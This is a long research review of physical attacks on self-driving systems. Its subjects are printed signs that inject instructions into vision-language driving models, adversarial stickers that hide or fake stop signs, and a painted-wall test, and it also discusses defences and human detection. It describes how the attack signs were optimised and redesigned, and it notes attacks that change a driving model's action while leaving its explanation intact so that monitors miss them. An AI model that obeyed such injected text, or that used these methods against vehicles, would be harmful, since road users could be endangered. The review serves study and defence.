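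Burbano and colleagues also tried a computed patch on a task in which a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. Their written signs succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases on the same task, but the comparison is rough because they tested the patch on a different model.

Lettering needs no fine detail, but the camera has to resolve it. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 road test, a stop sign grew from 30 to 416 pixels wide in the image as the car approached. If ten letters filled that width, each would be 3 pixels wide at first, too few to read, and about 42 by the end. Distance matters less if the car has already stopped, as in one of Burbano and colleagues' main examples, where it is waiting for pedestrians to cross. Passers-by can also read the sign.

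### How the researchers searched for effective signs

Burbano and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, found that an obvious instruction often failed. In one street scene, the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but it obeyed the same word in different colours. So they searched for the sign design $\pi$, meaning its wording and colours, that solves

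$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[\,f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi)) = y_i^{t}\,\big]$$

The function $g$ adds the sign to picture $I_i$, $f$ is the target model, and $y_i^{t}$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of pictures in which the sign works. As with stickers, searching over many pictures favours a sign that doesn't depend on one exact view.

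The search had two stages. In the first, another language model suggested short phrases, received the target's response to each, and suggested more until it had a list of about ten. In the second, software chose the phrase and colours together. It tried random combinations, kept the most successful, and drew the next batch mostly from similar ones. If half of the best signs in a round shared a phrase, roughly half of the next batch would use it.

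The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters, but must be able to query the model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the text prompt the vehicle gives the model. They say such prompts often leak or appear in product documentation, but a carmaker could keep its prompt secret.

### Success rates by task and model

The researchers tested three tasks: the drone landing, DriveLM, and CloudTrack, which helps a drone find a described vehicle. For CloudTrack, the attacker put text on an ordinary car to pass it off as a police car. The target models were GPT-4o (2024) and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model that can run on a vehicle's own computer, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

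The widely quoted 81.8% success rate on DriveLM is for attacks on GPT-4o, measured on the pictures used in the search. The table shows the results on new pictures, along with how often the model gave the attacker's answer without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
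| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

On the driving task, the signs added about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 18 for InternVL. The effect on InternVL is uncertain, because the two figures behind that difference each have a margin of error of about 15 points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better.

The DriveLM results come from GPT-4o or InternVL answering DriveLM's questions about still photographs of real streets, with the sign added digitally. These tests involved no driving, and neither model had been specially trained for it. The only full simulation was of the drone, which landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without one.

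Wording generally mattered more than appearance. In a separate driving test with signs meant to make the car go ahead, GPT-4o obeyed the fully optimised signs in 84% of cases and plain black and white signs in 66%, so an attacker with a good phrase could skip the colour search. Colour made a much bigger difference in the landing task, where it raised GPT-4o's rate from 25.5% to 72.8%. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the study's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that the team didn't yet understand why the models behave this way.

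Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also made the driving model choose a left turn while pedestrians were crossing. An attacker could use another language to make a sign less obvious to local people. Burbano and colleagues give only single examples and no success rate for each language, so their study can't show whether some languages work better than others.

### The test on a small robotic car

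The team then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second robot blocked the way, and the model had to output a command to stop or continue. The researchers put the sign either on the blocking robot or beside the route, and varied the lighting and the robot's position.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking robot | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
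| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. The signs still worked when printed and in poor light, although the rates seem to come from individual camera images, not complete drives. The researchers removed the sign altogether for the "no sign" condition. A sign with neutral words would have been a better control because it would have separated the effect of the instruction from that of an extra object in view. Still, an extra object alone is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 80 points.

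The model's commands depended on images from the robot's front camera. A road car with lidar or radar would have had other evidence of an obstacle.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

A second team, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), reached similar results with a different method in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They tested ten models on answering questions, planning and navigation. They chose the text's wording without knowing what the user would ask, and its position based on where the model was likely to focus its attention. The attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulation and over 80% of the time on a small ground vehicle with a camera. These results support the general finding that printed text can redirect such models, but they don't replicate the DriveLM result.

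Chang and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that Burbano and colleagues asked the model what the vehicle should do, which tests whether text can change an answer. A car usually already has an instruction, such as a passenger's destination, and the sign would have to override it. When Chang and colleagues gave seven models an explicit instruction, most ignored conflicting text in the picture, even though they could usually read it. On the image-editing task, GPT-4o followed plain misleading text in 7.8% of cases, and more persuasive wording raised this to at most 28.7%. But the text was small and in a corner of the picture, and the tests involved image editing and household robots rather than driving.

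Two driving examples used edited street photographs. In one, the model was told to drive ahead but planned a right turn because of an advertisement. In the other, it ignored a "Road Closed" sign and drove on. Training a model to disregard roadside text is therefore not a simple solution, because it must still obey signs like the second one.

Other researchers have attacked newer driving models without using written signs. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text input to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and changed both the model's reasoning and its path. An attacker at the roadside could not do this without access to that input. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) used digital pixel changes, computed with full knowledge of the model, to alter Alpamayo's driving action while preserving its written explanation. A monitor that checked only the explanation could miss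 such an attack.

An attacker might also try to delay a model instead of directing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. If a car's driving system had to wait for the model's answer, a late answer could matter as much as a wrong one.

### Ignoring text, or judging it

The simplest defence is to make the model ignore words. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instructs the vision encoder to disregard text, which makes it more resistant to misleading labels. But a car that ignored all text would miss temporary road signs and handwritten warnings. When Chang and colleagues filtered out every embedded instruction in their image-editing test, misleading text never succeeded, but the model didn't follow any helpful text either.

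Chang and colleagues' defence splits the work into three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in view, the second judges whether to trust them, and the third plans the action. This cut the average success rate of misleading text to about 2.5%, and most of the models still followed at least 90% of helpful instructions. Three calls take longer than one, however, which the researchers acknowledge could be a problem for driving.

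Burbano and colleagues considered requiring proof of a sign's origin, but a car on a public street has to deal with strangers, including road workers holding improvised signs. The researchers argue that a vehicle should check whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. A sign telling a car to drive into a crossing full of pedestrians would fail that test no matter who wrote it.

### Vision-language models in road vehicles

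None of these studies tested a written sign on a production car. How well the results apply to such cars depends partly on whether the vision-language model controls the car or only provides advice.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model to drive its cars. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes a mass-produced model that combines perception, prediction and planning, and uses lidar as well as cameras. In September 2026, the company began sending version 2.0 to nearly one million users, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). Li Auto calls the function assisted driving, so a driver should be there to correct its mistakes.

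XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, also uses a VLA model to drive. It planned to start rolling out its second version in March 2026, according to Monika in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. This version goes directly from images to actions without putting its reasoning into words, and Volkswagen is its first outside customer (CleanTechnica, 2026). Burbano and colleagues' CHAI attack changes a written command between the image and the action, a step that XPeng's design doesn't have. Words in view might still influence the car, but the CHAI success rates don't measure how often.

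XPeng's model may soon operate without a driver to correct it. The company has built a robotaxi that uses the model with cameras alone, and aims to run a fully autonomous service by 2027, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou*.

It is less clear which model Mercedes-Benz's new CLA runs. Electrek reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the car would ship with Alpamayo's reasoning abilities. But NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes Alpamayo as a teacher model, which developers use to train smaller models that run in cars. The CLA may therefore carry a smaller model trained using Alpamayo, and it is unclear how readily that model would follow written text. NVIDIA says the CLA's system is level 2, so the driver has to supervise it.

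In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) reports Mobileye's view that such an attack would matter only if a car relied entirely on a VLA model. Mobileye's own system combines several models with fixed safety rules. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail in February that no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model. Li Auto's newer system, as the company describes it, is close to being controlled this way, although separate safety software may still be able to overrule the model.

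Waymo's vision-language model supplies what the company calls semantic "hints" and does not control the car directly, because such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial reasoning. A false hint could still matter, since Waymo says the model can prompt the car to take another route or turn around. The final check looks for collisions, physically impossible paths and breaches of traffic law. It would probably stop a car from following a sign that directed it into pedestrians, but it might allow a needless detour along an open road.

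## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A car can still stop for a sign that its detector misses in some frames. The tracker carries earlier detections forward, some cars store a detected sign until they pass it, and a map or another sensor may indicate a sign that the camera missed. But an attack only has to hide the sign until the car is too close to stop. A car at 30 mph can't stop in time for a sign it first detects 10 metres away.

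### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

Wang and colleagues (2023) found that researchers had judged stop-sign attacks only by the detector's errors. They tested whether any of three published attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), would make a whole driving system run a stop sign. All three attacks use computed patterns printed on the sign.

They used their roadside footage to measure how often a detector found the printed signs in each five-metre stretch of the approach. Across five attack-detector pairs, the detectors missed the sign in about 45% of frames on average.

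They then ran tests in a driving simulator. The simulator supplied the sign's true position rather than an image of the stickers, and software deleted that detection at random, at the rate measured on the road for the car's distance from the sign. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot. The car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and a run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. None of the five pairings caused a violation.

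The tracker is the main reason that missed detections often don't change what the car does. One of the trackers that Wang and colleagues tested starts following a sign after four consecutive detections and drops it only after 40 consecutive misses. Suppose that an attack hides the sign in half of all frames, at random. A car at 30 mph records about 45 frames between 35 metres and 15 metres from the stop line, and there is about a 79% chance that at least four consecutive frames will contain a detection. Once the tracker has the sign, 40 misses in a row are practically impossible, so the attack would usually fail to affect the car.

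The random deletion may make the attacks look weaker than they are. In real video, misses tend to come in clusters, because a bad angle or a patch of glare lasts for many frames. A long cluster could cause the tracker to drop a track that it would have kept if the misses were scattered.

The result also depends on hard braking. With gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, violations occurred in 20% to 50% of runs with the unmodified FTE attack at 35 mph, depending on the tracker's settings. A car needs about 36 metres to stop from that speed with gentle braking, and the detector, YOLO v5, usually missed even a plain sign from that far away. Wang and colleagues give no violation rate for a plain sign under gentle braking, so the attack may not have caused all of those violations.

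### A redesign aimed at the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then changed how the software computes the patterns, in a method they called SysAdv. Earlier attacks had practised on all sizes of sign equally often, which doesn't match what a moving car sees. If a sign of width $L$ is at distance $D$, and the camera's focal length is $f$, the sign's width in the image is

$$s = \frac{fL}{D}$$

For a car moving at speed $v$ with a camera that takes $\eta$ images a second, the number of frames in which the sign has a width close to $s$ is proportional to

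$$\frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

So the car sees a sign 50 pixels wide four times as often as one 100 pixels wide. SysAdv samples sizes in these proportions.

It also concentrates on the distances that can change the outcome, from the minimum braking distance to roughly where the detector begins to find a plain sign.

The table shows how many of ten simulated runs ended in a violation. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not always stop for an unaltered sign.

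| Attack and detector | Speed | Original design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0 | 10 |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0 | 4 |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0 | 10 |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0 | 1 |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0 | 8 |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0 | 10 |

The redesigned signs caused 43 violations in 60 runs, or 72%. The study's claim that the violation rate rose "by around 70%" refers to this increase of about 70 percentage points from zero, in simulation, for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. A violation only required the simulated car to cross a line, not to crash.

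For FTE on YOLO v5, the detector's overall miss rate rose from 41% to 62%, but between 20 and 25 metres it rose from 12% to 93%. That range matters most at 35 mph, because the car needs about 20 metres to stop. A car at 25 mph is harder to fool because it needs only about 10 metres, so the attack has to keep working much closer to the sign. The detector missed the redesigned sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and the one violation at 25 mph involved a further modified version.

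Clothing had a larger effect in the same simulator. Wang and colleagues tested the adversarial T-shirt that Xu and colleagues designed in 2019, and the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs. This rose to 82% after Wang and colleagues redesigned the pattern. At 35 mph, the original shirt led to a collision in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector. But they added the pattern to the footage digitally. They also report no runs with a plain shirt, and the older detectors recognise people only at short range, so the car might have hit some pedestrians whatever they wore. The simulated car also had no lidar, which could have detected the person.

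### Four production cars on a car-park roof

Simulation can't show how a carmaker's own software behaves. For their later study of production cars, presented in February 2025, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. They don't say which four, only that they were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

They tested the same three attacks, now as hiding attacks on software they couldn't inspect. They computed each pattern for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, using two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed lim ​signs and one read both, which gave 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car.

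The researchers ran each combination three times on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, and the car drove past it at 5 mph, the roof's speed limit. They counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. They did not measure braking.

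All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. The table gives the results for the altered signs and for a separate memory test.

| Car | Sign | Combinations tested | Hidden in all three runs | Sign remembered after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

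Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never worked, so the attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67%. The papers that introduced the three attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when their patterns were transferred to unfamiliar models.

One car, C2, had a serious weakness that the average does not show. A driver passing either of the two successful signs in C2 would have seen no stop sign on the display. One of those signs used RP2, whose designers had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. FTE had the best reported rate, 89.8%, and its designers had used it to fool an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars here. Success on research models therefore did not predict which attack would work on these cars.

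Wang and colleagues tested each combination only three times, so an attack that worked 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing in all three runs. They argue that every run gave the car many chances to detect the sign, and that the outcome never varied within a combination. Driving each car past 14 different signs three times took more than two hours, and the light would have changed during a much longer test.

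The low speed probably made the attacks less effective, and the same signs might work better on a road. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has about six times as long to detect the sign.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands on the list, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. Different models of the same brand may use different cameras or software.

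The team's university, UC Irvine (2025), said the study showed that attacks can make signs undetectable to some autonomous vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. The tests on the cars supported only the first claim. Wang and colleagues studied false signs by calculation and on research models.

### Memory for signs

Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars kept a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a real sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, and waited up to 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every trial, and C1 never did.

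This spatial memorisation suits the way signs work. A speed limit takes effect where the sign stands, and all three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only as they passed the sign. A stop sign applies until the car reaches it, even if a lorry briefly blocks the view.

Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance. C1 had no memory but still displayed the stop sign under all six attacks, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did have memory. The carmakers' models may differ too much from the surrogates, or some may have learned to recognise damaged signs. Stored maps are an unlikely explanation, because no map would contain temporary signs on a car-park roof.

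### Why memory hinders hiding and helps false signs

If a car remembers every sign it detects, a hiding attack must succeed at every chance the car has to detect the sign. Suppose that there are $n$ chances and that the attack works at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds overall with probability

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n$$

An appearing attack has to work only once. It fails only if it fails at all $n$ chances, which has probability $(1-p)^n$, so

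$$P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table shows how quickly the two diverge.

| Chances to detect | Hiding, 90% per chance | Appearing, 10% per chance | Hiding, 50% per chance | Appearing, 50% per chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If a detector has ten independent chances to see a sign, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each chance succeeds in only 35% of approaches, because it must work all ten times. An appearing attack with a 10% success rate at each chance succeeds in 65% of approaches, because it needs to work only once. To hide a sign in 90% of approaches, an attack would need a 99% success rate at each chance.

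Independence is a simplification, because a pattern that fools the camera at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19 metres, where the light and the angle are almost the same. If every chance had the same outcome, memory would make no difference and both attacks would succeed with probability $p$. A real hiding attack with a 90% success rate per chance would therefore probably succeed in 35% to 90% of approaches, and a real appearing attack with a 10% success rate per chance would probably succeed in 10% to 65%.

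The probability also changes with distance, so Wang and colleagues multiply the rates for each stretch of road. They tested SIB over the last 30 metres against YOLO v3, the detector it was designed to fool. From the nearest five-metre stretch to the farthest, SIB hid the sign in 84.6%, 56.6%, 82.0%, 99.2%, 100% and 100% of frames. The average is 87%, but if the detector has one chance to detect the sign in each stretch, the probability that it misses every time is only 39%.

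Wang and colleagues' own estimate is 45.1%, averaged over several driving speeds and different assumptions about how long a car needs to memorise a sign. By the same method, the figure for RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and the figure for FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. For patterns transferred to six other research models, the average for the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars.

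SIB also has an appearing version. Measured frame by frame, the hiding version was about three times as effective as the appearing version when the attacker knew the model. When memory was included, the appearing version succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding version 45.1%. The gap was wider on unfamiliar models, at 64.2% against 12.4%. Memory also makes some technical refinements almost useless. One design raised the frame-by-frame success rate of false signs by 22 percentage points but the overall rate by less than two, because the simpler version's overall rate was already 98%.

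These calculations measure whether the car ever registers the sign, which is a stricter test for the attacker than whether the car stops. A car travelling at 30 mph that first detects the sign at 7 metres will display it but still run it. If only the stretches beyond 15 metres count, SIB's rates multiply to 99% instead of 39%. Memory therefore helps the car display the sign more than it helps the car stop in time.

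Even that 99% is uncertain. In the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v3 still detected a SIB sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. SIB's designers supplied the images for that sign, whereas the later one was the team's own reproduction. The two versions of the attack gave nearly opposite results against the same type of detector at the distance that matters most.

Tests of false signs on production cars fit the arithmetic. Ma and colleagues reported a 97% success rate for their artwork on two brands, far above the 6.67% for hiding signs, though the patterns and test were different. Ningfei Wang, who led the production-car study, told UC Irvine that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

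The effect of memory on misclassification depends on which reading the car keeps. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, an attacker who wants a 25 mph sign misread needs to succeed only near the sign, but if the first reading stands, the attack must work from far away. Wang and colleagues left this for a separate study.

### Earlier tests on single cars

Two earlier experiments made production cars misread speed limits. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) describe one of them in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. Their main difficulty was that they could not inspect the car's software or afford to print hundreds of signs. They used their own classifiers to generate about 1,500 altered speed limit signs, displayed them on a television and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. They then ran the photographs through a different classifier.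 About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the original sign, and the researchers chose which signs to print from that group.

Researchers placed printed signs around a test track in Israel and drove an unnamed car past them at 30 to 70 km/h, recording its sign readings from its internal data network. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those that did fooled it on almost every lap. The successes included an unexpected effect in which the sign reader froze for about a minute.

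The 40% applies to signs that had already passed a strict selection, so a newly computed sign would have been much less likely to work. However, an attacker could make the same selection and would need only one sign that worked. The figure is also hard to compare with the 6.67% from the later study, because Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, while the later team counted that as a success. Neither team measured a change in the car's speed.

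*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which used a Mobileye camera. The researchers first put four computer-generated stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the car read it as 85. They then removed stickers one by one until they needed only a short strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3. The car still read 85, and many people who saw the sign didn't realise that anyone had altered it.

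The misreading affected the car's speed through a feature that set the cruise control to the detected limit when the driver double-tapped a lever. When the driver did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. No one was hurt, according to Fortune (2020).

This is a system-level effect on a real car, but it needed old equipment and a driver who accepted the false limit. When McAfee tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, the tape did not fool it, though the testing was very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and McAfee called the work highly academic.

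### Maps, lidar and radar as checks

A map that recorded the road's true limit of 35 mph would have exposed the taped sign. Mobileye responded that future autonomous vehicles would use crowdsourced maps as well as sensing, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, but this statement was not based on a test.

Maps, like memory, should help more against attacks that hide real signs than against those that add false ones. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even if it fails to detect the sign. A false sign is harder to dismiss, because roadworks and accidents produce real signs that no map contains, and a car that ignored every unmapped stop sign would drive past some of them. Maps also offer little protection when an attacker hides a temporary sign.

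Lidar and radar are more useful for checking whether a person or obstacle is present. How much they help depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack fools the camera 80% of the time and that lidar independently makes the same error 5% of the time.

| Rule for braking | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 4% | 81% |
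| Brake only if both sensors report an obstacle | 81% | 4% |

If a car follows the cautious rule and brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, a hiding attack has to fool both sensors (a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance), but an appearing attack has to fool only one. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the reverse is true. Real systems also weigh confidence, distance and past frames, so they can do better than either rule, but they face the same trade-off. The Tesla that braked for projected phantoms in 2020 seems to have followed the cautious rule.

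An attacker may also try to fool both camera and lidar with one object. Wang and colleagues suggest checking camera detections of pedestrians against lidar, but warn that this is not a fundamental defence. They cite *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), in which Yulong Cao and colleagues attacked systems that combine the two sensors. The method alters an object's shape, which changes both the camera image and the laser reflections. A flat sticker or printed shirt has no comparable effect on lidar, so the attacker has to build and place a solid object.

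### A wall painted as a road

In March 2025, Mark Rober, an engineer who makes online videos, published a test of cameras against lidar. He put a foam wall across a road and had it painted to look like the road behind it. A Tesla Model Y drove into the wall with Autopilot set to 40 mph, according to NDTV. A Lexus with lidar stopped before reaching it, according to Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137*.

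The painted wall works as a hiding attack, although no software computed the picture. Paint can't disguise the wall from lidar, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lidar, because the two cars also had different software and brakes. Hagerty reports that critics complained Rober had not used the Tesla's system properly, and accused Luminar, the lidar's manufacturer, of paying for the result.

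Electrek reports that Autopilot was on and switched itself off less than a second before the crash, though some Tesla supporters said it had been off. When it switched off, the car was travelling at 40 mph and was less than 18 metres from the wall. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop even with hard braking, so a driver who waited for Autopilot to hand back control could not have avoided the wall.

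Another video maker, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with his own wall and two Teslas running Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced driver-assistance software. The first, a Model Y with an older computer and software version 12.5.4.2, never detected the wall, and the driver had to brake each time, according to InsideEVs. The second, a Cybertruck with newer hardware and version 13.2.8, stopped by itself twice. MotorBiscuit notes that the Cybertruck's runs were in the evening, when the painting may have matched its surroundings less well. The newer system may be better at detecting such a wall, but two runs in different light aren't enough to establish that.

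These videos show that a camera-based production car can hit a large obstacle that looks like open road. They give no failure rate, and a painted wall across a road is much harder to install than a sticker. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) lists Rober's test as a hazard rather than an incident because it damaged only the wall.

### How far the tests apply to robotaxis

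The sign tests on production cars all used vehicles with a driver. UC Irvine's announcement refers to driverless vehicles and mentions Waymo's weekly rides, but the researchers checked what four consumer cars displayed to the driver. The 2023 simulation was closer to driverless operation because no one could take over, but it used research software with injected camera detections and no lidar or map check.

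The Waymo T-shirt videos involved robotaxis in traffic, but they concern false signs and don't show whether a Waymo car would miss a real stop sign with stickers on it.

An attack that hides a permanent stop sign should have little effect on a robotaxi that has the sign on its map. A more revealing test would use a temporary stop sign, which the car would need its cameras to read, or a false stop sign where the map shows none. A useful test of either would record both the detector's output and whether the car stopped, and would repeat the runs with an unaltered sign or no sign.

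Results from one company's robotaxi might not apply to another's. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and that its robotaxi service is limited at night because pets are hard to see. If a robotaxi relies on cameras alone, an attack that fools them doesn't also have to fool lidar or radar, though the software may still reject a false object that moves or changes size implausibly between frames.

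## Whether drivers and other road users would notice

A driver approaching an altered stop sign can do four separate things: see that it looks odd, suspect that someone altered it on purpose, predict that the car will misread it, and take over in time. One driver may see black rectangles on a sign, blame vandals and expect the car to stop as usual. Another may never see the rectangles but brake anyway because the car hasn't slowed down.

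A driver can prevent a crash directly only by taking over. Seeing an altered sign, suspecting tampering or predicting the car's mistake can still help by giving the driver an earlier warning or leading someone to report the sign.

What the driver has to notice also depends on the type of attack. A hiding attack usually leaves a stop sign readable to people, so a driver watching the road knows the car should stop, whether or not the stickers look strange. In an appearing attack, the driver has to realise that the car is braking for something that isn't a sign.

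### Seeing that something looks odd

In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023), Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 US car owners online. Each person saw pictures of a stop sign with and without a computed pattern, and of a road with and without an adversarial patch that looked like dirt. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the picture showed a stop sign, or that it showed the lane lines clearly. They rated the altered versions much lower, so they could tell them from the clean ones. But the test was easy because everyone saw both versions as still pictures on a screen.

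*Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a virtual-reality study, came closer to driving. It put people in a simulated car that drove itself at 30 mph past three stop signs, and tracked their eyes. The car stopped at a clean sign and then at a dirty one, but ignored the third, which carried an adversarial pattern. The paper's summary lists 60 participants, but its results cover 89 to 91.

People looked at the adversarial sign for more than twice as long at a time as at the dirty one. They also rated it more abnormal, at 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.28 for the dirty sign. But the adversarial sign always came last, and it was the only one at which the car failed to slow down, so people may have stared at it because of what the car was doing rather than because of its pattern.

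The results cover eight adversarial signs. People looked longest at the SLAP pattern, which an attacker would project onto the sign, and at FTE, a printed pattern. They spent less time looking at the RP2 stickers. If the researchers divided people evenly among the patterns, only about 11 saw each one on each drive, so the ranking is uncertain.

The *Avara* researchers also tested whether standard measures of image similarity predict what drivers notice. Attack designers use these measures to keep their patterns inconspicuous. A common one is the L2 distance,

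$$L_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the original picture and $x'_i$ is its brightness in the altered one. Suppose that a faint tint changes 10,000 pixels by 2 brightness levels each, and a dark speck changes 16 pixels by 50 levels each. Both have an L2 distance of 200, but a person would probably see only the speck.

In the experiment, L2 distance had a correlation of 0.36 with how long people looked at a sign but −0.39 with how abnormal they rated it, so people tended to rate the more heavily altered signs as less abnormal. No measure correlated well with all three of gaze time, abnormality ratings and takeovers. Eight signs are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a low L2 distance is poor evidence that drivers won't notice a pattern.

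Bright stripes on the road were much harder to spot than altered signs. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, 60 people watched videos of simulated drives and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. They believed the study was about driving in different weather. They did not react to the false lane lines that sunlight made inside a shadow in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road.

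Viewers also pressed the bar when nothing was wrong. In the clear-day video without stripes, they did so in 14% of trials. With stripes, the figure rose to only 20%. This comparison slightly understates how often viewers noticed the stripes, because the researchers counted reactions to the stripes only while they were in view, but counted false alarms over the whole video. However, the simulated car was moving at only about 10 km/h, so viewers had far longer to look than they would at normal speed.

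The designer of an appearing attack wants the car to detect a sign where people see something ordinary. Ma and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Avara*, showed 121 people pictures that included their DiffSign artwork and asked whether each contained a real stop sign. The share who said yes was 90% for a genuine sign, 21% for DiffSign, and 68% for an earlier image-generator attack that had left the word "STOP" in its picture. A driver who took such a picture for a real sign would see nothing wrong when the car stopped.

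DiffSign was less successful at looking ordinary. Only 41% of people asked thought its pictures were likely to appear in daily life, though well above the 12% to 14% for two older computed patterns.

In a separate test with 100 people, the researchers removed one feature of the stop sign at a time. People still identified a stop sign in 35% of pictures without the usual shape, 28% without the colour and 19% without the word. With every listed feature removed, the figure was 16%, so removing the word alone had almost as much effect as removing them all. The detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of the pictures without the word, so a pattern can lack the feature people rely on most and still fool the detector.

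### Suspecting an attack

People who see something odd usually have a more familiar explanation than an attack. After the picture test, Zhang and colleagues showed each car owner one of two simulated drives, both about 11 seconds long. In one, the dirt-like patch made the car swerve into an oncoming truck. In the other, the car overshot an altered stop sign.

Of the 43 people who saw the crash, 28 blamed a malfunction or confusion in the car's AI, and 24 mentioned the state of the road. Several thought the patch was ice, a sensible guess because far more drivers have encountered ice than an adversarial patch.

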